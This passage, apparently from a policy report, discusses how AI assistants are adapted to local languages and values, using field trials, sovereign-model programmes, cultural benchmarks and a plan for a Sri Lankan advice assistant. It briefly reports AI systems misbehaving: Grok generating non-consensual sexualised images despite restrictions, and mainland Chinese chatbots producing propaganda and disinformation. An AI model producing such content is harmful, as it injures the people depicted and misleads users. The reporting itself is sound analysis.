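- **Safety.** ASHABot refuses to help reveal a baby's sex before birth, which Indian law prohibits.
- **Task.** Most speech software corrects a speaker's slips, but ReadAI had to preserve them because it was assessing how well children read.
- **Users.** Elderly eye patients preferred voice messages to typing.
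- **Domain.** VetBot gave treatments for goats to farmers who had asked about lambs, because the Tamil names overlap. Experts caught the mistake.

Dennison and colleagues conclude that human resources mattered more to safe and effective results than technical expertise alone. For one developer, collecting and preparing data made up about 80% of the work of fine-tuning.

Shiksha Copilot drafts lesson plans for government schools. GPT-4 wrote good plans in English but weak ones in Kannada, a language of southern India, while an Indian model called Sarvam 2B wrote fluent Kannada but weaker lessons. The developers therefore had GPT-4 write each plan in English and Sarvam translate it. Teachers hand their plans in to supervisors, so they wouldn't have used any that didn't follow the state's official format. The education experts involved knew this, and that neighbouring Telangana used a different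 format.

The experts then changed the content. The model had suggested Caesar salad as an example for explaining vitamins, but few children in rural India have eaten it. The team told it to use Indian examples, and the experts divided the state of Karnataka into north, south and coast, which differ in food, climate and dialect. Each plan offers examples from several regions, and the teacher picks one. The activities need few or no materials, because many classrooms have none.

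One group of teachers corrects the plans and checks them against the curriculum, and classroom teachers then adapt them to their pupils. In each state, the first group has about 800 plans to review for each of six grades. At 20 minutes a plan, that would take 1,600 hours, and the work starts again whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's experts doubts that this arrangement can last.

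PROMPTS is a service of Jacaranda Health, the organisation that made UlizaLlama. It works by text message, so mothers with basic phones can use it without paying for data. Jacaranda starts the service in a county only after signing an agreement with the county government, and the service carries the county's name. People labelled about 100,000 real messages, many mixing English with a local language, to train a small model that estimates what a mother wants and how urgent it is. Medical and urgent questions go to trained staff, and a language model answers the rest.

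The language model can handle about 80% of the nearly 12,000 questions the service receives each day. The team lets it answer directly in Swahili, which it handles well. When they added Hausa, a help desk member reviewed each answer until the developers trusted the model, so local staff decided when it could work without them.

The study had no comparison group, so these accounts can't prove that participation caused the success. All eight projects were free, non-profit and in use, so the study offers little evidence about commercial products or projects that collapsed. The researchers interviewed no farmers, mothers, patients or pupils. Two of the researchers had helped to build three of the systems, though neither was among the people interviewed.

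Most of what the experts added was also language, facts, law and official policy. Such additions can make a product work well in a place without anyone asking what people there value. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose government favours natural farming, FarmerChat uses only that government's documents, so a farmer who wants advice on pesticides won't get it from FarmerChat, whatever other farmers think. Dennison and colleagues report that subtler harms, such as bias about caste, culture and identity, "received no attention" because the teams lacked time and money.

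### How participation might improve a product

The best-supported benefit of local participation is knowledge that a developer abroad wouldn't have had, such as the lesson-plan format or the overlapping names for goats and lambs. Much of this knowledge is easy to use once somebody mentions it, so even consultation can provide it.

Local people may also have different priorities, which more knowledge won't reveal. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) points out that even when several pictures of an object are all accurate, the community still has to choose how it wants others to see it. A Sri Lankan company might plan to spend its budget on better Tamil, while patients would rather it fixed the memory feature that exposes a diagnosis to everyone who shares the phone. The patients can change the plan only if they have some influence over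 the budget.

Participation can also increase trust. Mothers treated PROMPTS as a government service, while many farmers who saw Facebook advertisements for FarmerChat suspected a scam. But trust helps people only if the product is trustworthy, because a county's name on a text message would also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The power to object matters most when the company and the community disagree. Participants in the four workshops behind *Co-Producing AI* (2025) wanted the people affected by a system to have decision rights. They also wanted budgets to cover childcare and travel, without which many people can't use those rights. These opinions don't show that products improve when communities can refuse them.

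### The Penda Health trials

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has run some of the strongest tests of an AI product that local staff helped to design. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who treat most patients in Kenyan primary care and have less training than doctors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the first, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The second runs in the background and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

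Testing with staff changed many details. The team had planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and felt awkward changing it. The check now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Red warnings about gaps in a patient's history appeared too often, so Penda loosened the rule that triggered them. After feedback from clinicians, the tool also stopped recommending tests that Penda's clinics couldn't do.

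In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who rated a sample of the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and only 29 of the 108 raters were from Kenya.

A separate trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better with the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit.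 Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged that notes and treatment plans improved. The tool cost 4 cents per patient. Clinicians could still refuse its advice, and they disregarded it for 232 of the 1,000 red warnings that the panel reviewed.

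Both studies compare a tool with no tool. Neither included a version built without Kenyan staff, so they can't show how much the staff's changes contributed. Korom and colleagues provide limited evidence. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left warnings unresolved only slightly less often than their colleagues would have, judging by the warnings the tool recorded but didn't show those colleagues. The gap grew after Penda introduced coaching by respected colleagues. But Penda also began showing clinicians how they ranked against one another, and it had recently made the software faster. The coaching was also meant to get clinicians to follow the tool, which is different from letting them change it.

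### Two Chinese chatbots

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, come closer to comparing methods of local adaptation. They built PreA, a chatbot that questions hospital patients and writes a report for the specialist. They refined it with 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 doctors and 38 nurses from 11 Chinese regions. They then fine-tuned a copy on recordings of 515 local consultations and tested both versions on 300 simulated patients.

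Experts who didn't know which version they were reading scored the original model at 4.67 out of 5 for diagnosis and the fine-tuned copy at 2.47. The copy had picked up local doctors' habits, including their unfriendly tone, and offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases. Recordings may therefore mislead a company that hopes to learn local values from them, because what people do under pressure in a crowded clinic may not be what they think is right.

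Tao and colleagues conclude that designing with local people works better than passively collecting their data. Their experiment doesn't fully support this. Fine-tuning on raw recordings made this chatbot worse, but both versions contained the jointly designed instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patients and nurses had made it better. The judges also came from the panels that had helped develop PreA. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, calls the finding a hypothesis to test.

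A randomised trial with 2,069 real patients compared the PreA chatbot with usual care. Consultations took 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 without it, but the trial tested the chatbot as a whole, so it doesn't show how much local participation contributed to the difference. Basu notes that patients had to spend time with PreA beforehand, and that shortening such brief consultations may not be good for them.

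An overlapping team built a second chatbot, P&P Care, for people at home. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* how the team changed it after residents tried it. Twelve of 20 people in a Beijing pilot preferred speaking to typing, so the team added voice input. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, connections were so bad that only four of ten people could finish a consultation, so the team made parts of the chatbot work offline. When older people asked for help starting a conversation, the team gave them videos of 30 seconds or less.

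The trial of P&P Care had 2,113 participants, and those who watched the videos before using the chatbot showed more awareness of their health needs. Both groups used the jointly designed chatbot, so the trial measures the effect of the videos, not of the joint design. An ordinary pilot that gave residents no role in the design might also have revealed the bad connections.

These trials give good reason to involve local people in finding faults, but much weaker reason to expect that giving them a binding vote will produce better answers. The case for a binding vote rests mainly on fairness to the people affected. None of the trials was a clean test. In a clean test, two teams would have the same model, budget and deadline, but only one would work with a group of local people who had power over decisions. Local judges would then compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

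### Objections to participation

Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies can use participation to make a product look fair while keeping control of it. The danger is real, and it resembles the paradox of participation that Png describes. An outsider can check for it fairly easily by asking a company to name one decision that local people changed against its wishes. A company that can't name one should describe its work as user research rather than participation.

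Sloane and colleagues also point out that participation is work, often without pay or credit. ReadAI's 2,900 volunteers labelled 33,000 recordings in 475 hours, or about ten minutes per volunteer, which is a modest favour to a non-profit. Asking people to do the same work unpaid for months to improve a product that a company sells would be harder to defend. Masakhane's volunteers are in a different position because they choose their projects and put their names to the results. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examines both Masakhane and Te Hiku and argues that participants should benefit from their work. A company that earns money from the product should pay them.

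Local elites may also take over the consultation. If the company asks Sri Lankan organisations to send "community leaders", it will probably meet senior monks, officials and professionals from Colombo, most of them men. They may know little about how a plantation worker's family talks about death, and some will have interests of their own. Drawing names by lot makes this less likely, but confident and educated people still tend to dominate meetings, so the company also needs separate groups and secret votes.

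Delay may be the most serious objection, since people go without a product they could be using. A developer at PROMPTS told Dennison and colleagues that waiting a year for better commercial models could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. Waiting for a committee could have the same effect. But local review didn't have to delay the launch of PROMPTS, because staff could check the Hausa answers while mothers used the service. The Sri Lankan company can likewise release help with letters and forms first, and hold back advice about illness until local people have reviewed it.

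### A participation plan for the Sri Lankan assistant

The company could form a panel of 24 residents, drawn by lot from survey respondents who agree to take part. It would have eight Sinhalese, eight Tamils (four of them from plantation families) and eight Muslims. At least half should be women, and at least eight members should have been seriously ill or have nursed a dying relative. Members wouldn't need to own a smartphone or read well. Because the three groups have equal numbers, the panel's votes can't replace the survey as a measure of national opinion.

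Six professionals would advise the panel: two clinicians who care for dying patients, a family lawyer, a counsellor, and one editor each for Sinhala and Tamil. An independent facilitator, whom the panel could replace, would run the meetings and write the agenda with the panel's members.

There is no standard rate of pay for such work. Researchers paid annotators in India about $4.40 a day for *GENDIS* (2026) and $19.50 an hour for *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026). The company might pay residents $10 an hour. That is generous in Sri Lanka, where the minimum wage is roughly $100 a month, so some may fear losing it. The company should therefore guarantee the money for a fixed two-year term, regardless of what members say or how they vote.

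| Item | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| 24 residents, 60 hours each at $10 | $14,400 |
| Six professionals, 50 hours each at $25 | $7,500 |
| Interpreters, travel, childcare and care for relatives | $12,000 |
| Facilitator | $8,000 |
| Total | $41,900 |

If the assistant earns $200,000 a year in Sri Lanka, the cost is about a fifth of that revenue. The company could ask the model's developer to share the cost, since better Tamil answers would help the developer's other customers. A much smaller company could start by paying 12 residents a total of $3,600 for 30 hours each.

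The panel needs to know before it starts which decisions belong to it.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which views come first in answers on disputed family questions, and what counts as a good example | The panel, using the survey results |
| Whether the assistant remembers conversations on a shared phone by default | The panel |
| Medical and legal facts | The professionals, who must answer the panel's questions |
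| Refusals that protect people's rights, such as refusing to help arrange a child's marriage | The company, which must give reasons; the panel can't overturn them |
| Choice of model and total budget | The company, after publishing the panel's advice |
| New uses of the examples and recordings that local people make | A Sri Lankan trust that holds them and licenses them to the company |

The trust borrows from Te Hiku's licence. It might let the company use the examples for this assistant for two years and require a new request before anyone trains another product on them. The trust has to settle these terms before training begins, because the examples are hard to remove from a model once it has learned from them.

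The panel also needs the power to suspend advice and block launches. Any member who sees a dangerous answer should be able to suspend the assistant's advice on that subject for 72 hours while the professionals review it. A majority of the panel, or six of the eight members from any one group, should be able to block a new feature or the launch of advice on a sensitive subject until the company fixes the problem. Because six members of one group are enough, Tamils or Muslims can protect themselves without Sinhalese votes.

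A veto can hurt people too. Six members might try to block all answers to gay users, or information about a wife's legal rights, so the veto should never cover emergency help, accurate information about the law, or protection from violence. The company can appeal to an arbitrator both sides chose in advance if it thinks the panel has exceeded its powers, but the feature stays off during the appeal.

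The company can promise only what it controls. Because it rents its model, the developer could change the answers overnight. The contract should require notice of changes and let the company keep the old version long enough for the panel to check the new one. If the developer won't agree, the panel should know this before its members accept their seats. (A later section covers complaints from users who aren't on the panel.)

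The company could also run the comparison that the published trials lack. It would save a copy of the assistant before the panel first meets, then give a few of its own staff the same budget as the panel to improve that copy without the panel's help. After six months, local judges would compare the two versions in Sinhala and Tamil without knowing which was which. If the staff's version did as well as the panel's, the company could hold fewer meetings and spend the money on more testing. The panel should keep its stopping rights either way, because its members would still have to live with the assistant's mistakes.

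## Whether locally built models fit local values better

A residents' panel can give Sri Lankans power over one company's product, but the underlying model still has a foreign owner. Many countries want a "sovereign" model, which domestic institutions build or adapt and present as a national alternative to foreign ones. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian developer Sarvam AI, warns against depending on foreign models and calls for models that work by voice in Indian languages. Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, which sells the processors these projects need, makes the grander claim that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history" (quoted in Chae, Kim and colleagues, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, 2025).

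A locally built model might handle the language better, know more about the country, give advice closer to what people there think is right, or be easier for the country to control. It could have any of these advantages without the others. For example, a model could write excellent Tamil and know every hospital in Jaffna, but still follow American norms when talking to a daughter about her dying mother. A Sri Lankan ministry could also have complete control over a model whose advice most families disliked.

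### What each route inherits

Training a model from scratch gives the builder the most control, because the builder chooses the training text, the example answers and the tokenizer, which is the program that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. A tokenizer designed around English may cut a Tamil sentence into several times as many pieces as its English translation, which makes Tamil slower and more expensive to process. Projects that start from a foreign model usually keep its tokenizer.

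The cost of training follows a rule of thumb:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six calculations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) for each token of training data. In *LatamGPT*, a set of slides about a Latin American model, Florez (2026) applied this rule to 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The total is 8.4 × 10²³ calculations, which Florez estimated would take 39 days on 128 Nvidia H200 processors. That is optimistic, because each processor would have to do almost 2,000 trillion calculations a second, roughly its advertised maximum. At a more usual rate of 400 trillion, training would take about 190 days and, at $3 an hour per processor, cost about $1.75 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

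Two trillion tokens is also a modest amount now. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-32B model on 36 trillion, and the same 128 processors would need more than four years to repeat that training.

Continuing the pretraining of a foreign open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Adding 300 billion tokens to a 70-billion-parameter model takes 15% of the calculations in Florez's example. On the same assumptions, that would take about four weeks and cost about $260,000. But the builder inherits the original's design and most of its knowledge and leanings, and new training can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

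Light fine-tuning is the cheapest option and keeps the most from the original model. It can change how a model answers, but it adds little knowledge, and the original model's attitudes are likely to remain on any subject the training examples don't cover.

Even a local model trained from scratch can pick up foreign values. Bhatia and colleagues found that the example answers used in training had the most influence on the values of the models they tested. If an Indian developer has an American model write those answers, the new model is trained on the American model's judgments too.

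### Three programmes in late 2026

AI Singapore, a national programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) describes a version built on Qwen3-32B with technical help from Alibaba. Alibaba said the model had been trained on another 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text, which is less than 0.3% of the amount used in its earlier training.

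AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a May 2026 version that starts from a newer Qwen model. AI Singapore trained it by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one, in this case another Qwen model. It covers English and seven regional languages, including Tamil. Singapore paid for this work and supplied the training set, but Alibaba made both the starting model and the larger model it learned to imitate. AI Singapore tells deployers that it has not trained the model for safety and that they must do so themselves.

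Chile launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 to counter the industry's American bias, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026). About 60 institutions in 15 countries took part. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian school textbooks among the sources of training data. The team further pretrained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 300 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it.

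In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, a researcher who blogs as vgaraujov compared the released model with three others. All the questions were in Spanish, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (104,847 questions on Latin American culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (500 regional questions that people reviewed) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
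| MMLU-ProX (academic reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The table suggests that the regional text explains only a small part of Latam-GPT's lead over newer models on CHOCLO, although vgaraujov credits the text for that lead. Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points, but Meta's chat version of Llama, which lacks the regional text, beat Gemma by 6.3. Both Llama and Latam-GPT are more than twice Gemma's size, and larger models tend to remember more obscure facts. Latam-GPT's remaining gain of about 2 points over Llama came with a loss of nearly 16 points on academic reasoning. Forgetting is the most likely cause of that loss, though nobody outside the project can check without the version from before fine-tuning. The Latam-GPT project made both cultural tests, and neither measures values.

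Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*), the most expensive route. Its latest open-weight model, Sarvam-105B-1711, costs 25 rupees per million output tokens, and the company claims it roughly matches Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, on benchmarks (Kanchwala, *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). Even if it does, that wouldn't show whether the model's advice suits an Indian family. Although Sarvam warns against foreign dependence, it now offers customers Chinese models too (Bordoloi, 2026, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*).

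### Domestic models on questions about home

In October 2025, Chae and colleagues published a test of ten models in six languages. They took between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per language from sources such as citizenship tests, school examinations and civil-service examinations. These are the percentages of correct answers for five models from or for the region, beside OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama 3:

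| Questions | Home model | Home model's score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.32 | 81.65 | 45.87 |
| French | Mistral-123B (Mistral AI) | 95.24 | 98.10 | 81.90 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.72 | 87.59 | 37.93 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 45.82 | 72.69 | 47.14 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61.39 | 95.05 | 62.38 |

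Of the locally built models, only Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o on its own country's questions. The percentages fit a test of 109 Chinese questions, which would make Qwen's lead only four questions. GPT-4o led Typhoon by 26.87 points, but Typhoon is a small model, so the gap reflects size as well as origin. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3 8B, which SCBX adapted to make Typhoon. Typhoon scored slightly lower than Llama on the Thai questions, and the Nordic model scored slightly lower than Llama on the Norwegian ones. HyperClovaX did not beat GPT-4o on the Korean questions, but it beat the other two large foreign models by more than 14 points.

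These models are all old now, and the questions test knowledge much more than values. One question is which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty.

Chae and colleagues had 15 native speakers rate written answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted local norms and common understanding. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. On questions about Korean customs, GPT-4o scored 4.8 and HyperClovaX 4.3. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. The story scores look like averages of three people's ratings, so one extra point from a single rater could account for HyperClovaX's lead. On Norwegian customs, Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8 and GPT-4o 5.0, a gap too wide to come from one rater's score. The study also found that several domestic models were easier to misuse than the foreign models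 they were meant to replace.

### Models that share their makers' opinions

Even if domestic models are mostly less knowledgeable, their answers might still be closer to local opinion. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) tested this on two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. They asked each model, in English and Chinese, whether it agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo. For example, the American models agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models disagreed.

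The researchers converted the answers into scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. On every dimension, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do. Changing the language of the questions usually made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they were made and don't adapt to the user.

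This evidence is weaker than it sounds. For the main comparison, the researchers used only statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed, which makes the difference between the groups look bigger but doesn't determine its direction. They also questioned the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so the effect of a model's origin can't be separated from the effect of language.

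In a stricter comparison using all the statements, GPT-4.1 and Qwen both scored 0.18 on long-term thinking in English, and Llama and DeepSeek both scored 1.09. The American and Chinese models therefore had the same average, although American and Chinese people differ widely on this dimension. DeepSeek's responses about hierarchy also resembled those of the American models. Qwen's were closer to the Chinese pattern.

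The study used two models per country, so one unusual model can change the result. It makes it plausible that a developer's home country affects a model's opinions, but it doesn't establish that a model built in Sri Lanka would share Sri Lankans' opinions.

### A head start in the home language

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, compared how about 80 models did in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions needed local knowledge and others didn't. The researchers estimated how able each model was and how hard each question was, using the formula:

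chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Nearly every model did better in English on general questions. On local questions, using a region's language helped models from that region more than it helped other models. The table converts the average gains into percentages for an imaginary model that gets half the local questions right in English.

| Local language | If it gained as much as models from the region | If it gained as much as other models |
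|---|---|---|
| Arabic (two models from the United Arab Emirates) | 69% | 47% |
| Chinese (six models from China) | 74% | 57% |
| French (three models from France) | 67% | 59% |

A model that has the relevant knowledge might still do badly in Arabic because it processes Arabic poorly. To separate language skill from knowledge, Zhang and colleagues measured how much switching to the local language changed each model's score, then subtracted the change on general questions from the change on local ones. The difference favoured the local language in 98% of cases, and more strongly for models from the region. So some models probably contain more knowledge about a place than their answers in its language show, and better language training could help them use it.

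Adapting a foreign model had less consistent effects. All five adapted models answered local questions better in their target language than in English. After the subtraction, the Greek and Polish models still had a larger advantage than general models, but the Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one. Two models built for Europe had no extra advantage on this measure across four European languages. This is a warning for regional projects, though it comes from only two models. The study didn't include Sinhala or Tamil.

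### How all three results can be true

The October study compared how much different models know, and the February study was about opinions. The June study compared each model's answers in different languages, so a domestic model can gain a lot from its home language and still know less than a foreign one. Suppose an Emirati model answers 50% of questions correctly in English and 69% in Arabic, while an American model drops from 80% to 78%. The American model is still more accurate in Arabic, so it is the better choice for an Emirati who wants correct answers.

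An Emirati user might find that an American model describes the customs of a family funeral accurately but gives advice that no relative would accept. A developer can improve a model's accuracy about local customs without bringing its advice closer to local values, and vice versa.

None of the three studies asked people in a host country to compare advice from domestic and foreign models on questions that people there disagree about. LKValues came closest for Sri Lanka, but many of the values it tests are common to other societies. Domestic models can be better at the local language and have more local knowledge if their builders have enough money and skill. It is reasonable to hope that they also fit local values better, but there is not much evidence that they do.

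### Taiwan and imported restrictions

Taiwan has a strong reason to care where a model comes from, because its people share a language with mainland China, whose government claims Taiwan and restricts what AI services on the mainland may produce. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned the public about five mainland apps, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi, after finding that they produced propaganda for the Chinese Communist Party, biased history and disinformation (Focus Taiwan, 2025). A deputy minister then told legislators that no government agency may use mainland AI applications (Taipei Times, 2025). The bureau's findings should be checked independently because part of its job is to guard against China, but they agree with what American lawmakers reported about DeepSeek.

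A locally built model can still reflect another country's viewpoint, as happened in Taiwan. In October 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a chatbot in traditional Chinese characters, adapted from Meta's Llama 2. When someone asked who led "our country", it named Xi Jinping, and it gave the mainland's national day as Taiwan's. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) links the errors to the enormous amount of mainland text online.

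SEA-LION's users could face a less obvious version of this problem. AI Singapore can train a Qwen model to write good Tamil without changing what the model omits about Chinese politics. The tests that AI Singapore lists cover translation, summaries, reasoning and cultural knowledge, but not political omissions. A deployer in Colombo should add tests for these, for example by asking in Tamil about Chinese loans for Sri Lankan ports and comparing the answers with an American model's. A local editor should read both sets of answers, because the American model will have its own leanings.

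A locally built model can carry restrictions set by the user's own government. The only local model that beat GPT-4o in October 2025 came from China, where the law requires public AI services to uphold official values, and a Tibetan user gains nothing from that. If a Sri Lankan ministry paid for a model, officials could make it favour the Sinhala majority or soften its answers about the end of the civil war. Schools and clinics might have to use that model, whereas they can drop a foreign product more easily. Whoever pays for such a model should therefore publish its behaviour specification, let outsiders test it in every national language, and have disputed answers settled by a body the ministry can't dismiss.

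### Reasons to build without better scores

A country can reasonably prefer a locally built model even if it does worse on tests. A foreign developer can raise its prices, withdraw a version or change the model's advice overnight, and the developer's government can order it to cut off the country's access. A hospital or court that depends on the model would have no quick replacement.

Downloading a model's weights removes much of this risk, but the copy becomes outdated, and developers may stop releasing new versions. A country whose engineers have never trained a model would then have no way to replace its outdated copy. This is the best argument for training some models locally, and it holds even if the resulting model is mediocre, because the engineers learn from the work.

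Bargaining power depends less on training a whole model than on having local data and tests. AI Singapore could move from Meta's models to Alibaba's because it could take its regional data and tests with it. Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, describes Singapore as a proving ground where American and Chinese suppliers compete, which presumably helps it get good terms. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, vgaraujov argues that Latin America's data and tests will stay useful longer than Latam-GPT's weights, because newer models overtake the weights within months and anyone can use the data to improve those models. Te Hiku's licence for Māori recordings shows that a community can share data without giving up control of it.

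Local control is also limited when a model described as "sovereign" depends on foreign computing infrastructure. Latam-GPT runs on Microsoft's cloud, and in October 2026 Microsoft offered $250,000 in credit for further use, valid until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Sahasranamam, in *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI*, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%. India is less constrained than most countries, with over 34,000 publicly funded processors.

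Cost is an argument against building national models. If a ministry forces a weak one on its schools, children can end up with worse tutoring than a foreign product would give them, and the money spent on the model might have paid for teachers.

### When to adapt, share or build

Adapting a foreign model makes sense when an open-weight one already reads the language well and its faults are in its manner or its knowledge of local facts. This approach suits nearly every company and most small countries. Developers should keep their data, tests and example answers in a form that works with any model, and compare each adapted version with the untouched original. If the original does better, as Llama 3 did against Typhoon on Thai questions, they should go back to it.

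A shared regional model suits countries that speak the same language or similar ones and can't each pay for their own model. Latin America fits this description well. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) reports that governments there are discussing shared computers and common rules on data. Each partner needs to run its own tests of the model and have a say over its answers about that country's people. Otherwise the model will present the largest country's customs as those of the whole region. The partners also need to commit money for years, because a model that nobody updates soon falls behind models that can be downloaded for free.

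Building a model from scratch is worth considering if a country has a large population, its own processors, years of funding and a reason to distrust every foreign base model. India meets most of these conditions. A country whose language existing models barely handle might also build its own, starting with a small model for speech or translation. Any country that builds its own model should have courts, journalists and minorities who can challenge it safely, or the state will gain another channel for its own views.

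In Sri Lanka, the best choice depends on the language. Several developers already serve the market of Tamil speakers in India, Singapore and Malaysia, so Sri Lankan Tamils can start from SEA-LION or an Indian model and correct it for their own dialect and family customs. Sinhala has almost no speakers outside the country, so nobody else has much reason to pay for Sinhala text. Public money would therefore do the most good by funding an open collection of Sinhala text that every developer can use under a Sri Lankan licence. The company behind the advice assistant shouldn't build its own model. The computing alone for Florez's 70-billion-parameter model would cost the company almost nine years of its Sri Lankan revenue. For a small fraction of that, it could pay local judges to tell it which existing model gives the best advice.

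## Monitoring, complaints and enforcement after release

The model that gives Sri Lankan families the best advice at launch may not do so six months later. Its developer will update it, laws and hospitals will change, and users will ask things that nobody thought to test. The developer therefore has to keep checking the model, and outsiders need some way to make the developer act when it doesn't want to.

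### What the deployer has to run

Someone has to read real conversations in every language the product uses. Suppose the assistant has 20,000 conversations a month, a tenth of them in Tamil. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 Tamil conversations. If 1% of Tamil conversations contain a dangerous answer, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With 300 Tamil conversations, the chance rises to about 95%, so the company should sample each language separately. Reading 300 conversations in each of three languages, at four minutes each, takes 60 hours a month and would cost $900 to $1,710 at the rates the Re3Culture researchers paid.

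These conversations include diagnoses, debts and family secrets. The company should ask users for permission in plain Sinhala, Tamil or English, separately from the terms of use, and let them refuse without losing the service. Software should remove names and numbers before anyone reads a conversation, but a local reviewer could still recognise the only teacher with cancer in a small village. Reviewers therefore shouldn't read conversations from their own district, and the company should delete the copies after about a month.

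People with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse permission, so the sample will miss some of the worst answers. Staff can partly make up for this by posing as users who ask about domestic violence or being gay.

The reviewers should live in Sri Lanka or know it well, because a translator abroad may render a new ethnic slur as a harmless word. When reviewers find a fault, they should enter it in an incident record with the date, the language, the model version, the question and answer, who might come to harm, and what the company did about it. Public registers can't replace this record. The OECD's register, for example, would probably never include bad advice in Tamil that hurt one family. A typical entry, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), is based on an investigation by an international news agency.

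Before the company moves users to an updated model, it should rerun its 40 test questions and its safety test. Developers sometimes change a model without notice, so the company should also ask the assistant the same few questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) includes "Who can suspend use?" among the minimum questions an organisation should settle for each AI system. The residents' panel can suspend advice on a subject, but its members won't always be on call. The company therefore needs a named person on duty at all hours who can switch off advice on one subject in one language without asking the sales staff. Users should then see helpline numbers and the nearest hospitals instead of an error message.

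### A complaint procedure for a chatbot

The UN Guiding Principles set eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts. Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011) traces these criteria to five pilot projects. The middle column of the table below paraphrases the criteria, and the last column applies them to the Sri Lankan assistant.

| Criterion | What it requires | What the company could do |
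|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the procedure, and somebody answers for its fairness | Have someone outside the company decide appeals |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help if they need it | Run a free telephone line in all three languages, as well as a button in the app |
| Predictable | The steps, times and possible outcomes are clear | Answer within three days and decide within 30, or on the same day if a life is at risk |
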